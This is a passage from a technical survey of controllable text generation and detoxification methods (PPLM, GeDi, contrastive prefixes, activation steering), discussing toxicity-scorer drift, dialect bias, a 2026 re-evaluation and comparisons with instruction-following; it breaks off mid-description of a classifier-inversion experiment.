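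In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) checked Perspective's scores against human judgement. Their DeepMind team, which included Dathathri, the first author of the PPLM paper, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried three ways of detoxifying it: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering the output, and PPLM. The output filter generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier accepted, or the least toxic if it accepted none.

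The next table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Intervention | Toxic prompts (%) | Non-toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 44 |
| PPLM | 76 | 25 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 41 | 17 |
| Output filter | 31 | 5 |
| All three | 8 | 1 |

On this task, choosing among finished texts with the output filter worked much better than following gradients with PPLM. The filter also takes far less computation than PPLM's repeated passes, since it needs at most four ordinary continuations for each text it returns.

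For the human test, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations for each setting. They deliberately included many with high Perspective scores and later reweighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three annotators from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. According to these judgements, the interventions reduced toxicity on average, and the average human ratings mostly followed Perspective's. But after strong detoxification, the annotators judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

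The way Jigsaw scaled the scores would produce this effect. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. In text with that balance, a score of 0.75 means the odds that a comment is toxic are 3 to 1. In text that is 5 per cent toxic, the odds fall to 3 × 5/95, or about 0.16 to 1, which is a probability of 14 per cent, assuming the classifier separates toxic from harmless text equally well in both settings. As a method makes toxic text rarer, false alarms therefore make up a larger share of the high scores.

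Many of the false alarms involved identity terms. With the strictest training-data filter, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further could therefore remove such words rather than abuse.

### Effects on dialects and identity terms

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) measured this side effect for both PPLM and GeDi by computing the perplexity of harmless tweets written by people under the steered models. Higher perplexity here means that a model is less likely to write such tweets, not that its own output is less fluent. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in White-Aligned English, a dialect associated with white Americans, and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

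As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's exponent ω, the perplexity of African-American English tweets grew to as much as 400 times that of White-Aligned English tweets. The exponent can turn a slight bias in the helper into a large one. Suppose the helper gives a text a 50 per cent chance of being clean if the next word is neutral, but 45 per cent if it is "gay". At ω = 30, GeDi multiplies the probability of "gay" relative to the neutral word by 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, which makes it about 24 times less likely.

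Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered a model's training data. Filtering made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text, but the loss rose more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English, and more for text about female actors than about male actors. The unfiltered model had predicted text about both groups equally well. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text best.

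They also tested prompts in both dialects, and the automatic and human scores gave different results. The first two columns show how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last two show average human toxicity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 100 continuations per cell.

| Model | Perspective, African-American (%) | Perspective, White-Aligned (%) | Human, African-American | Human, White-Aligned |
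|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72 | 59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered training data | 22 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the continuations of African-American English prompts as more toxic before and after filtering. The human ratings show no clear difference between the dialects, since the gaps are within the ratings' standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

A method can do harm even if it barely changes the predictive loss. Welbl and colleagues show that if an output filter accepts at least a fraction ε of texts, each n tokens long, it can raise the loss by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. If it accepts one in a hundred texts of 100 tokens each, the bound is 0.046. A filter could therefore reject every sentence about women and still raise the loss only slightly.

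Welbl and colleagues think the trade-off may be avoidable, because a less biased toxicity classifier might reduce toxicity without it. They also defend treating reclaimed slurs as unsafe in a language model's output, although this might look like bias. Their reason is that members of a group can safely use a slur the group has reclaimed, but a language model belongs to no group. They accept that some applications would need a different rule.

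### Changing scores and the closure of Perspective

Jigsaw periodically retrained Perspective without always announcing it, so the same text could receive different scores in different years. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a drop of 46 per cent, although the paper reports 49. Many changes were clearly corrections. For example, the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. The prompts that lost their toxic label often contained words such as "black" and "white", so older tests had probably penalised some harmless text about race.

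Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored saved outputs from GPT-2 large, PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and two other detoxification methods. Toxicity scores fell, but the first four kept almost the same positions relative to one another. The most important exception for later research was UDDIA, a 2022 method whose developers had taken their baseline scores from the 2021 DExperts paper. Its average worst-case score fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent within months of publication. When all the outputs were scored with the same version of the toxicity scorer, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the older methods than its developers had reported.

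An old toxicity table can therefore still show which of its methods did better, if all the texts were scored at about the same time. But percentages from different papers are not comparable, so GeDi's 20.5 per cent in the 2022 test cannot be compared with a figure from 2021 or 2024. Even the prompts would change if someone repeated the experiment, because Qian and colleagues chose them using a threshold on Perspective scores. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore published outputs every time and to treat scores for unpublished outputs as out of date.

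That advice will soon be impossible to follow. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores will remain a reference point for existing benchmarks, but nobody will be able to get Perspective scores for newly generated text.

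Any later comparison with PPLM, GeDi or contrastive prefixes will need to score all the outputs, old and new, with a different measure of toxicity. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and reflects the same notion of toxicity, including a tendency to flag text about minorities. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with openly available weights reported alongside them.

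## The 2026 re-evaluation under common conditions

Most comparisons of PPLM, GeDi and prefixes came from researchers who were testing a method of their own. Lorandi and Belz, who had no method in the test, ran 12 systems on the same prompts, scored the texts with the same classifiers and compared some of the scores with those first published. GeDi controlled sentiment much better than PPLM. Several systems' scores differed greatly from their original results, but some of these differences come from faults in the rerun.

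Contrastive prefixes were not among the 12 systems. The closest method included is Prior CTG, which also steers GPT-2 medium with a prefix. The study dates from 2026, but its results describe old models because the search for systems took place in September 2023 and nearly all the steering methods tested use GPT-2.

### From 110 papers to 12 systems

Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of language-processing research, for papers on controlled text generation. They found 110 that proposed a new model or control method. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or the inclusion of given keywords, and only ten came with both public code and trained models. Two of the ten used topics that did not match the others', which left eight. Lorandi and Belz added PPLM and CTRL, which many of the papers use as baselines, and two chat models steered by written instructions.

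They cite the contrastive-prefix paper, which is in the Anthology, but do not say why they left it out. The requirement for public code and trained models is a likely reason.

Prior CTG comes from *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022), by the group behind CAT-PAW. An encoder turns each training text into a latent vector, and prefix-tuning trains the system to turn that vector into a prefix from which the frozen GPT-2 can reproduce the text. The vectors of all the positive texts may form an irregular cloud. A normalizing flow, a chain of reversible transformations, maps this cloud to a simpler shape. To write a positive text, the system picks a point in the simpler shape, runs the flow backwards to get a latent vector, and steers GPT-2 with the matching prefix.

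A contrastive prefix, in comparison, is one fixed set of vectors for all texts, and its training contrasts the labels with each other. Prior CTG's scores show that a prefix can control GPT-2 medium well, but not how well contrastive prefixes would have scored.

### Prompts and results

The prompts came from four sources: 35 openings from the PPLM experiments, 5,000 "neutral" web prompts from the DExperts experiments, 1,571 items from a test set of very short stories, and 625 captions from a sentence-similarity benchmark. For each prompt, every system generated one text per target with each of three random seeds. This produced about 43,000 sentiment texts per system.

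The headline scores are averages weighted by the number of prompts, so the web prompts account for 69 per cent of the weight and the PPLM openings only 0.5 per cent. Each control score is an average over three classifiers. The table leaves out the chat models and the keyword systems. BOLT adds trained biases to the base model's next-token scores.

| System | Base model | Sentiment control (%) | Perplexity | Topic control (%) | Perplexity |
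|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | GPT-2 medium | 92.6 | 75 | 84.3 | 152 |
| DisCup | GPT-2 large | 91.5 | 118 | – | – |
| GeDi | GPT-2 XL | 91.2 | 99 | 84.0 | 112 |
| PPLM | GPT-2 medium | 73.8 | 30 | 72.1 | 28 |
| BOLT | GPT-2 large | 63.6 | 17 | – | – |
| CAT-PAW | GPT-2 medium | 61.1 | 129 | 62.0 | 20 |
| DExperts | GPT-2 large | 50.4 | 65 | – | – |
| CTRL | its own | – | – | 40.6 | 18 |

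GeDi beat PPLM by 17 points on sentiment and 12 on topic, but its text had three to four times the perplexity. GeDi's text was also more varied. In the sentiment test, 88 per cent of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 62 per cent of PPLM's and 69 per cent of Prior CTG's.

### How far the scores depend on the judge

Lorandi and Belz used three classifiers because a single one can mislead, and their results support this. For sentiment, they used DistilBERT and T5 trained on film reviews, and DeBERTa trained on Yelp reviews. For topics, all three classifiers were trained on AGNews. The last column shows the score by majority vote, where a text counts as a success if at least two classifiers accept it.

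| Task | System | DistilBERT (%) | T5 or BERT (%) | DeBERTa (%) | Average (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| | GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 97.4 |
| | PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| Topic | Prior CTG | 87.0 | 85.6 | 80.2 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| | GeDi | 85.8 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| | PPLM | 68.6 | 65.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 65.3 |

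(The second judge was T5 for sentiment and BERT for topics.)

GeDi's sentiment score is 97.6 per cent when T5 is the judge and 81.0 per cent when DeBERTa is. GeDi leads both tasks under a majority vote, but Prior CTG leads both when the judges' scores are averaged. Lorandi and Belz chose the average because DeBERTa agreed least with the other two judges and would usually be outvoted by them. That choice is reasonable, but it determines which system ranks higher, so the study does not show which of them controls text better.

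DeBERTa's own errors probably explain much of GeDi's low score. When the researchers tested the judges on Yelp reviews with known labels, DeBERTa was right 86 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent for T5. It rarely labelled a negative review positive, but it recognised only 73 per cent of the positive reviews. Even a perfect system would therefore score only about 86 per cent on similar text when judged by DeBERTa. GeDi's results fit this pattern, with near-perfect scores for negative text and lower, more variable scores for positive text.

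Prior CTG was not affected in the same way. Its developers had supplied the DeBERTa judges for both sentiment and topic, so they may have made development choices that suited those judges. The study does not test this.

PPLM's topic scores are well below GeDi's according to two judges but slightly above them according to DeBERTa. DeBERTa is a set of four yes-or-no classifiers, one per topic, and its developers had used only the classifier for the target topic. Lorandi and Belz instead ran all four and took the topic with the highest probability. Because the classifiers were trained separately, one may tend to give higher probabilities than the others, so this procedure can favour its topic. That would help PPLM if the favoured topic were science, the only topic PPLM ran on.

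### SLOR and perplexity

For fluency, Lorandi and Belz prefer SLOR to perplexity. Its formula is

SLOR(S) = ( ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S) ) / |S|

Here p_M(S) is the probability a scoring model gives sentence S, p_u(S) is the product of its tokens' probabilities without any context, and |S| is its length in tokens. Suppose a plain six-token sentence has ln p_M = −18 and ln p_u = −36, and an equally natural sentence of the same length with a rare word has ln p_M = −24 and ln p_u = −42. Their perplexities are about 20 and 55, but both have a SLOR of 3.

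The researchers' main evidence for SLOR comes from the two chat models. Falcon, for example, had an average perplexity of about 3,100 in the sentiment test, although its SLOR was higher than GeDi's. They conclude that perplexity penalises good text made of less common words. But a few extreme texts could also produce a high average perplexity alongside a good SLOR. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 100,000, the average is about 1,020. SLOR is on a logarithmic scale, so an occasional extreme text hardly changes its average.

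For the steering methods, SLOR adds little. The formula can be rewritten as

SLOR = U − ln(perplexity)

where U is the average surprise of the tokens without context. Adding the logarithm of each system's published perplexity to its SLOR gives roughly 16 for all seven steering methods in the sentiment test. U is therefore nearly the same for all of them, and SLOR differs between them almost only because perplexity does. The correlation between the two measures, with the chat models left out, is −0.98. PPLM's better SLOR (12.9, against 11.5 for GeDi) is the perplexity result in another form and does not confirm it independently.

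SLOR also fails to penalise repetition. A rare word that has just appeared is easy to predict in context but still improbable out of context, so repeating it raises the score.

### Original and rerun scores

Six systems had published results on prompts that the new study also used, which gave eight pairs of control scores.

| Task and prompts | System | Original (%) | Rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
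| Sentiment, PPLM prompts | Prior CTG | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| | BOLT | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| | PPLM | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| | CAT-PAW | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| Sentiment, neutral web prompts | DExperts | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| | DisCup | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Topic, PPLM prompts | Prior CTG | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| | CAT-PAW | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five scores fell and three rose. The correlation between the old and new scores is 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Lorandi and Belz conclude from this that published claims "may substantially misrepresent true system capabilities".

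The table supports that less strongly than it appears to. With eight pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so the test could detect only close agreement. The result also depends heavily on one pair, DExperts. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.74, just short of significance for seven pairs, and the count becomes four falls and three rises.

The original and rerun scores for CAT-PAW may not be directly comparable. Gu and colleagues' sentiment score was an average probability over a range of steering strengths, whereas the rerun counted successful texts at one setting. For topic control, the rerun tested CAT-PAW only on science.

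PPLM's rise from 78.8 to 82.2 per cent is also larger than it seems, because the original figure came from the full procedure, including the selection step, which the rerun left out. In the 2019 ablation, gradients alone scored 64.4 per cent with the same classifier, about 18 points below the rerun, though the rerun used different judges.

A narrower check repeats a published evaluation unchanged. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) did this and found that results could differ even with the original code and trained models. It also found errors in the original reporting. Old and new scores thus often disagree in this field, and either can be wrong.

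### DExperts without its steering

For DExperts, the fault is almost certainly in the rerun. The method steers by raising the ratio between its two helper models' probabilities to a power α, and the appendix to the 2026 study gives α as 0.0. Any positive number to the power of zero is 1, so this setting leaves GPT-2 large unsteered.

The rerun's score of 50.5 per cent for DExperts is consistent with this, because it is close to the 50.0 per cent that Liu and colleagues measured for the unsteered model on the same neutral prompts. The instructions they published with their code set α to 3.2 for positive text and call for a negative value for negative text.

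Because of the mistake, the DExperts row in effect provides the unsteered baseline that Lorandi and Belz did not include, though only for sentiment and for texts of up to 20 tokens. It also means that the highest share of distinct words in their diversity results, listed under DExperts, came from ordinary GPT-2.

A second system, Multi CTG, shows the same pattern. It combines a learned vector for each attribute into a single prefix, which the researchers used to control sentiment and topic together. It matched the target sentiment in 50.1 per cent of texts, the target topic in 24.9 per cent and both in 12.5 per cent. With two sentiments, four topics and so eight combined targets, a system whose texts did not depend on the target would score almost exactly the same. Control had apparently failed altogether, though the cause is not clear from the published settings.

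No reply or correction to the study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Its code and all the generated texts are public, so anyone could check both cases.

### Uneven conditions for PPLM and GeDi

Lorandi and Belz gave PPLM an advantage on sentiment. They put the target's name, such as "positive:", before each prompt that PPLM's GPT-2 received, then removed the label from the output. GeDi's base model received only the prompt. In the 2022 comparison, a one-line instruction alone brought GPT-2 medium almost to the 73.8 per cent that PPLM scored here. A bare label is a weaker hint than a sentence, but it probably accounts for part of PPLM's score.

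This is consistent with an earlier test on the same neutral prompts, in which Liu and colleagues measured averages of 89 per cent for GeDi and 57 per cent for PPLM across positive and negative targets. GeDi's overall score in 2026 was less than three points higher, but PPLM's was 17 points higher. Differences in base model and settings may also have contributed to these increases.

In the topic tests, PPLM had a much easier task than GeDi. Its word lists cover science, computers and space but not sport, business or world news, so it ran only on "science/technology", while GeDi and Prior CTG ran on all four topics. Science was the easiest topic for every system. In Krause and colleagues' tests on openings of news stories, a classifier assigned 68 per cent of unsteered GPT-2 XL's texts to science. The 2026 re-evaluation has no unsteered score for topics, but if its prompts produce similar results,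 PPLM's 72.1 per cent is barely an improvement on no steering.

Some settings also differ from those in the original papers, although the stated aim was to keep them. PPLM ran with a step size of 0.1 on one of the two tasks, probably topics, compared with published values of 0.01 for topics and 0.03 for sentiment. GeDi ran with an exponent ω of 30, which matches the published setting for sentiment, but Krause and colleagues used 150 for topics. GeDi might therefore have scored higher on topics with ω set to 150.

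Finally, GeDi used a larger base model than PPLM and could generate texts twice as long, and longer texts give a classifier more evidence. The study therefore compares the systems as released, which helps someone choosing between packages but does not isolate the effect of the steering methods.

### Controlling sentiment and topic together

Earlier studies usually scored two-attribute control by averaging the two success rates. Lorandi and Belz also counted how often a text met both targets, and this rate was much lower than the average.

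| System | Sentiment (%) | Topic (%) | Average (%) | Both at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.9 |

An average of about 74 per cent thus means that only about half the texts had both attributes right. The shares in the last column are close to the product of the two separate rates, as they would be if success on one attribute were independent of success on the other. The concatenated contrastive prefixes of 2022 scored 66 and 65 per cent separately on texts meant to be negative, so if the same holds for them, only about 43 per cent of those texts had both the right sentiment and the right topic.

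The study's text describes PPLM as the best method for two-attribute control, but its table shows higher scores for Prior CTG on both measures. The two-point gap would mean little even if both methods had been tested on the same task. PPLM was presumably tested only on science again, because it had no word lists for the other topics, while Prior CTG was tested on all four.

### The findings on PPLM and GeDi that hold up

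GeDi's lead on sentiment holds despite these faults. The lead ranges from 8 points with DeBERTa to 24 with T5, and the label in front of PPLM's prompts should have narrowed it. GeDi's larger base model probably doesn't fully explain the lead, because GeDi also scored higher with classifiers when Krause and colleagues ran both methods on GPT-2 XL and when Qian and colleagues ran both on GPT-2 medium. The exception is the experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which PPLM controlled sentiment more strongly, perhaps because GeDi ran without its filter.

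This lead is over PPLM without its selection step. If selection added as much here as it did to the classifier's score in 2019, PPLM would reach about 88 per cent. That is above GeDi's score when DeBERTa is the judge, but below GeDi's scores with the other two judges.

The 12-point lead on topics has no such support, because the two systems did not write about the same topics. GeDi's own score of 84 per cent across four topics is better supported. The three judges' scores were within about five points of one another, although all three judges had learned the topics from the same news collection.

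The texts do differ in fluency and variety, but steering may not be the main cause, because the two methods also used different sampling settings. PPLM sampled from the ten most probable tokens at a reduced temperature, while GeDi sampled from the 50 most probable, with a penalty on tokens already used. Both of GeDi's settings raise perplexity and variety even without steering. In the DExperts experiments, where both methods used the same top-p setting, PPLM had the higher perplexity.

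Lorandi and Belz used only automatic scores, with no human readers, and list this among the study's limitations. PPLM's text had lower perplexity and less variety than GeDi's, so it may have been clearer or merely more repetitive, and only human ratings could show which.

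## Steering compared with simply instructing the model

Researchers designed PPLM, GeDi and contrastive prefixes for models that could only continue a text. Later models learned to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a positive review. In most comparisons, instructions control common attributes such as sentiment and toxicity about as well as steering does, or better. Steering did better in some tests of narrow categories and combined attributes, and users can adjust its strength. The instructed models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and current models probably follow instructions better.

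### Human ratings of instructed and steered text

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) used three families of 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT), each with a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Their instruction for sentiment was "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment", and they did not try to improve the wording.

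They compared this with FUDGE, DExperts, Air-Decoding and NeuroLogic, which extends the text from each candidate token and scores the result. All four are forms of weighted decoding, like GeDi, but the test did not include GeDi itself, PPLM or contrastive prefixes. Three paid workers rated each text from 1 to 10, with 50 texts per method for sentiment and toxicity and 20 for topic. The table shows the main results for Mistral.

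| Version | Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No control | 6.48 | 7.26 | – |
| | FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.63 | – |
| | NeuroLogic | 7.42 | 7.57 | – |
| | DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 | – |
| Instruction-trained | Instruction | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 |
| | FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 |
| | NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 |
| Human | Written by Ashok | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 |

The instruction beat the best steering method by 0.2 to 0.6 points on toxicity and sentiment in all three model families. These gaps are modest, and with 50 texts per method some could be due to chance, but all of them favor the instruction. The instructed Mistral texts were also at least as fluent as the steered ones. Instructions and steering are compared here as alternatives, although a user could combine them.

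### AxBench: instructions against activation steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared instructions with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as it processes each token. The simplest version, difference-in-means, needs texts with and without the wanted concept:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

h′ = h + α × w

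Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h′ is the changed activation, and α sets the strength. The method first scales w to length 1. For an invented example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the averages are (2, 5) with the concept and (−1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so w is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 10, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (7, 10).

The method needs no backward pass during training or generation, so it avoids most of PPLM's computation. However, it adds the same vector whatever the text contains, whereas PPLM calculates a new change for every token.

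The benchmark has 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues built training sets of 144 examples per concept and steered the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter instruction-trained Gemma 2 models. For the competing method, they had another language model write an instruction for each concept and put it before the user's request.

A language model then scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, answering the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the test requests and measured the result on the other half.

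| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (trained changes to weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

(Each figure is an average over tests at two layers.)

The instruction tied for the best score on the smaller model and had clearly the best score on the larger one. Its score was 50% higher on the larger model, while the steering vectors did no better on it than on the smaller one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that steering did not benefit from whatever made the larger model better at following instructions.

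The test also suits instructions because every concept in it began as a written description. It therefore cannot show which approach works better for attributes that are hard to describe.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low result for sparse autoencoders. These networks break activations into many features, each intended to represent one concept. With a supervised procedure for choosing and labelling the features, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA. This is a large improvement, but LoRA had scored lower than simply instructing the model.

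### The chat models in the 2026 re-evaluation

Lorandi and Belz tested two instruction-trained models from 2023 alongside the steering methods: Llama 2 chat (70 billion parameters) and Falcon Instruct (40 billion). They asked each model to write a fluent English text with a given opening and a target attribute, such as "positive sentiment" or "sports topic". A second version of the instruction added two worked examples. The table gives the share of texts that had the target attribute.

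| System | Sentiment (%) | Topic (%) | Both at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, instruction only | 90.7 | 55.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2, with examples | 82.1 | 51.1 | 39.3 |
| Falcon, instruction only | 79.8 | 45.9 | 29.3 |
| Falcon, with examples | 65.8 | 39.0 | 24.6 |
| GeDi | 91.2 | 84.0 | – |
| Prior CTG | 92.6 | 84.3 | 53.9 |
| PPLM | 73.8 | 72.1 | 51.9 |

On sentiment, Llama 2 came within two points of the best steering methods without any labelled examples, and it beat PPLM by 17 points. On topic, it trailed GeDi and Prior CTG by almost 30 points. PPLM's figures involving topic can't be compared with the others because it was run only on science and technology.

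The wording of the instruction probably explains part of the topic gap. The judging models were trained on four topics from a news collection, in which "world" means foreign affairs, but the instruction gave only the word itself. World and business were the weakest topics for most systems. Ashok and Póczos set the target as "World News" and used human raters. The raters scored the instructed Mistral above every steering method, even though it had a tenth as many parameters as Llama 2.

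Adding examples made both models worse, and the choice of examples may explain why. For about 70 per cent of the prompts, the "positive" example was a neutral sentence about the Moon's interior cooling and contracting, and the "negative" example was an equally neutral one about the size of a company's sail. These examples could have taught the models to ignore the requested sentiment.

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised methods consistently outperform general-purpose models. Their sentiment results only weakly support this. Their topic results support it more strongly, but come from one short instruction and two models that are now three years old.

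In the study, Llama 2 needed about 138 GB for its weights, some 15 times as much as GeDi. It took 1.9 seconds per text, less than either GeDi or PPLM, although it ran on a different GPU. Adding an instruction takes almost no extra memory or time for someone who already uses a large chat model, but the steering methods may be the only ones that fit on a single small GPU.

### Emotions and dialogue acts

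When Shin and colleagues evaluated ECO decoding on dialogue, they also tried simply instructing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to reply with a given emotion, a given dialogue act, or both. A dialogue act is the purpose of an utterance, and their dataset has four: informing, questioning, directing and committing to something. The table compares the instructed Llama 2 with Director, steered by ECO decoding.

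| System | Emotion alone (%) | Act alone (%) | Emotion, with act (%) | Act, with emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, instruction | 76.3 | 40.1 | 58.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama 2, steered | 75.7 | – | – | – |
| DialoGPT (176 million parameters), steered | 82.8 | 71.6 | 81.2 | 61.2 |

The instructed model scored 31 points lower than the small steered model on dialogue acts, and the gap was about the same when it had to control both attributes. In that combined test, it scored 29.6 per cent on dialogue acts, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance with four possible acts.

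On emotion, however, steering the same Llama 2 model worked no better than instructing it. There is no corresponding test for dialogue acts on this dataset, but on a second dataset the steered Llama 2 reached only 42.5 per cent on acts, compared with 67.9 per cent for the steered DialoGPT. Llama 2's low scores may therefore be due as much to the model itself as to the use of an instruction.

The steered systems also had more information about the labels. Their classifiers were trained on the same dialogues as the judge, while the instruction gave only the label, such as "commissive", without a definition or examples. The paper does not specify whether the researchers used the chat version of Llama 2, which would matter a good deal. The experiment shows that a bare label is a poor way to request a technical category, but it did not test instructions that explained the category well.

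### What became of PPLM's and GeDi's mechanisms

Activation steering resembles PPLM because both change a frozen model's internal state during generation. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) lists them together for that reason. But the survey by Wang and colleagues traces activation steering to earlier work that extracted steering vectors from language models, and does not include PPLM in that history. It is therefore not documented that activation steering developed from PPLM.

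Wang and Sha (2024) explicitly build on PPLM in *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting*. They argue that PPLM's changes to the model's internal state lead to repetitive text, and that an ordinary trained prefix is too rigid because it stays fixed. Their method combines the two approaches and takes the following steps before each token.

1. The model processes the text with a set of prefix vectors in front.
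2. An attribute classifier scores the resulting internal states.
3. The gradient of the classifier's loss updates the prefix vectors, usually three to five times.
4. The model uses the updated prefix to choose the next token.

Wang and Sha's method leaves the stored states of the text unchanged, whereas PPLM alters them directly. But a language model has not been trained with a prefix that keeps changing, so they also train it with reinforcement learning, using LoRA to limit the number of trained parameters. The reward combines the classifier's score with a penalty for drifting from the original model. This training means the base model is no longer strictly frozen, so the method loses one of PPLM's main advantages.

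GeDi's comparison of wanted and unwanted text has a close relative in contrastive decoding, which Wang and colleagues define by the formula

new probabilities = softmax( z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

where z⁺ and z⁻ are two sets of next-token scores and α is the strength. A token gains probability if it scores higher in the first set than in the second. DExperts is one of their examples. Another is ROSE, a safety method that gets both sets of scores from written prompts.

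ROSE runs the same model once with an ordinary prompt and once with a "reverse" prompt designed to bring out unsafe answers. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the reply can start only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The example below uses invented probabilities and α = 1.

| First word | Ordinary prompt | Reverse prompt | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
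| Sure | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The model would have started with "Sure", but the contrast makes "Sorry" six times as likely. The two prompts replace GeDi's two labels, so there is no helper model to train. Instructions and steering can also work together, since the instructions define the attribute and the contrast strengthens their effect.

The connection between earlier and later methods is clearest for weighted decoding. Shin and colleagues name GeDi and DExperts as earlier examples and note that ECO decoding could in principle work with both. The survey's account of contrastive decoding starts from DExperts, and the DExperts paper had tested that method against GeDi. ROSE's formula is clearly similar to GeDi's, but the similarity alone does not show that ROSE was derived from GeDi.

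### Trained prefixes as cheap fine-tuning

Li and Liang presented prefix-tuning as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning, and the survey by Wang and colleagues still describes it that way. The survey also covers prompt tuning, a simpler related method that trains vectors only at the model's input. Both are now alternatives to LoRA and similar methods for adapting a large model. In AxBench, LoRA and LoReFT steered the smaller model almost as well as an instruction did, but the benchmark did not include prefixes.

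CompMCTG, a 2024 benchmark, allows a more direct comparison of contrastive prefixes with later methods. Systems had to write restaurant reviews with four attributes at once: sentiment, the supposed gender of the writer, type of cuisine and verb tense. The main test used combinations of attributes absent from the training data. A system that ignored its targets would score about 42.5 per cent, because cuisine has five values and the other attributes have two each.

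Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, quote its results for GPT-2 medium. One test left out one of the 40 combinations, and the other left out half of them.

| Method | One combination left out (%) | Half left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| FUDGE | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| Prior CTG | 54.6 | 52.3 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| Meta-CTRL, the benchmark's own method | 68.7 | 65.8 |

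Contrastive prefixes came within two points of the newest method in both tests, while PPLM did no better than chance. The benchmark's creators had their own method to promote, but no reason to favour contrastive prefixes over PPLM. PPLM's scores could still reflect poor settings, and the table doesn't include GeDi. The results suggest that training helps when a text has to meet several conditions at once.

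### When satisfying a classifier does not control the text

Bing and Shao's own experiment, published in August 2026, tests a different use of a classifier's gradients. Their model controls text through a concept code, a list of 32 numbers for each attribute. During training, an encoder turns a real review into a code, and a classifier predicts the attributes from that code. An injector uses the code to adjust each layer of the text generator, which is a pretrained model with small LoRA additions.

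At generation time there is no review to encode, so the code must come from another source. One option is classifier inversion, which takes a desired label and searches for a code that the classifier maps to it. The search starts from the classifier's weights for that label and follows the classifier's gradients for 50 steps, until the classifier predicts the desired attributes from the code.

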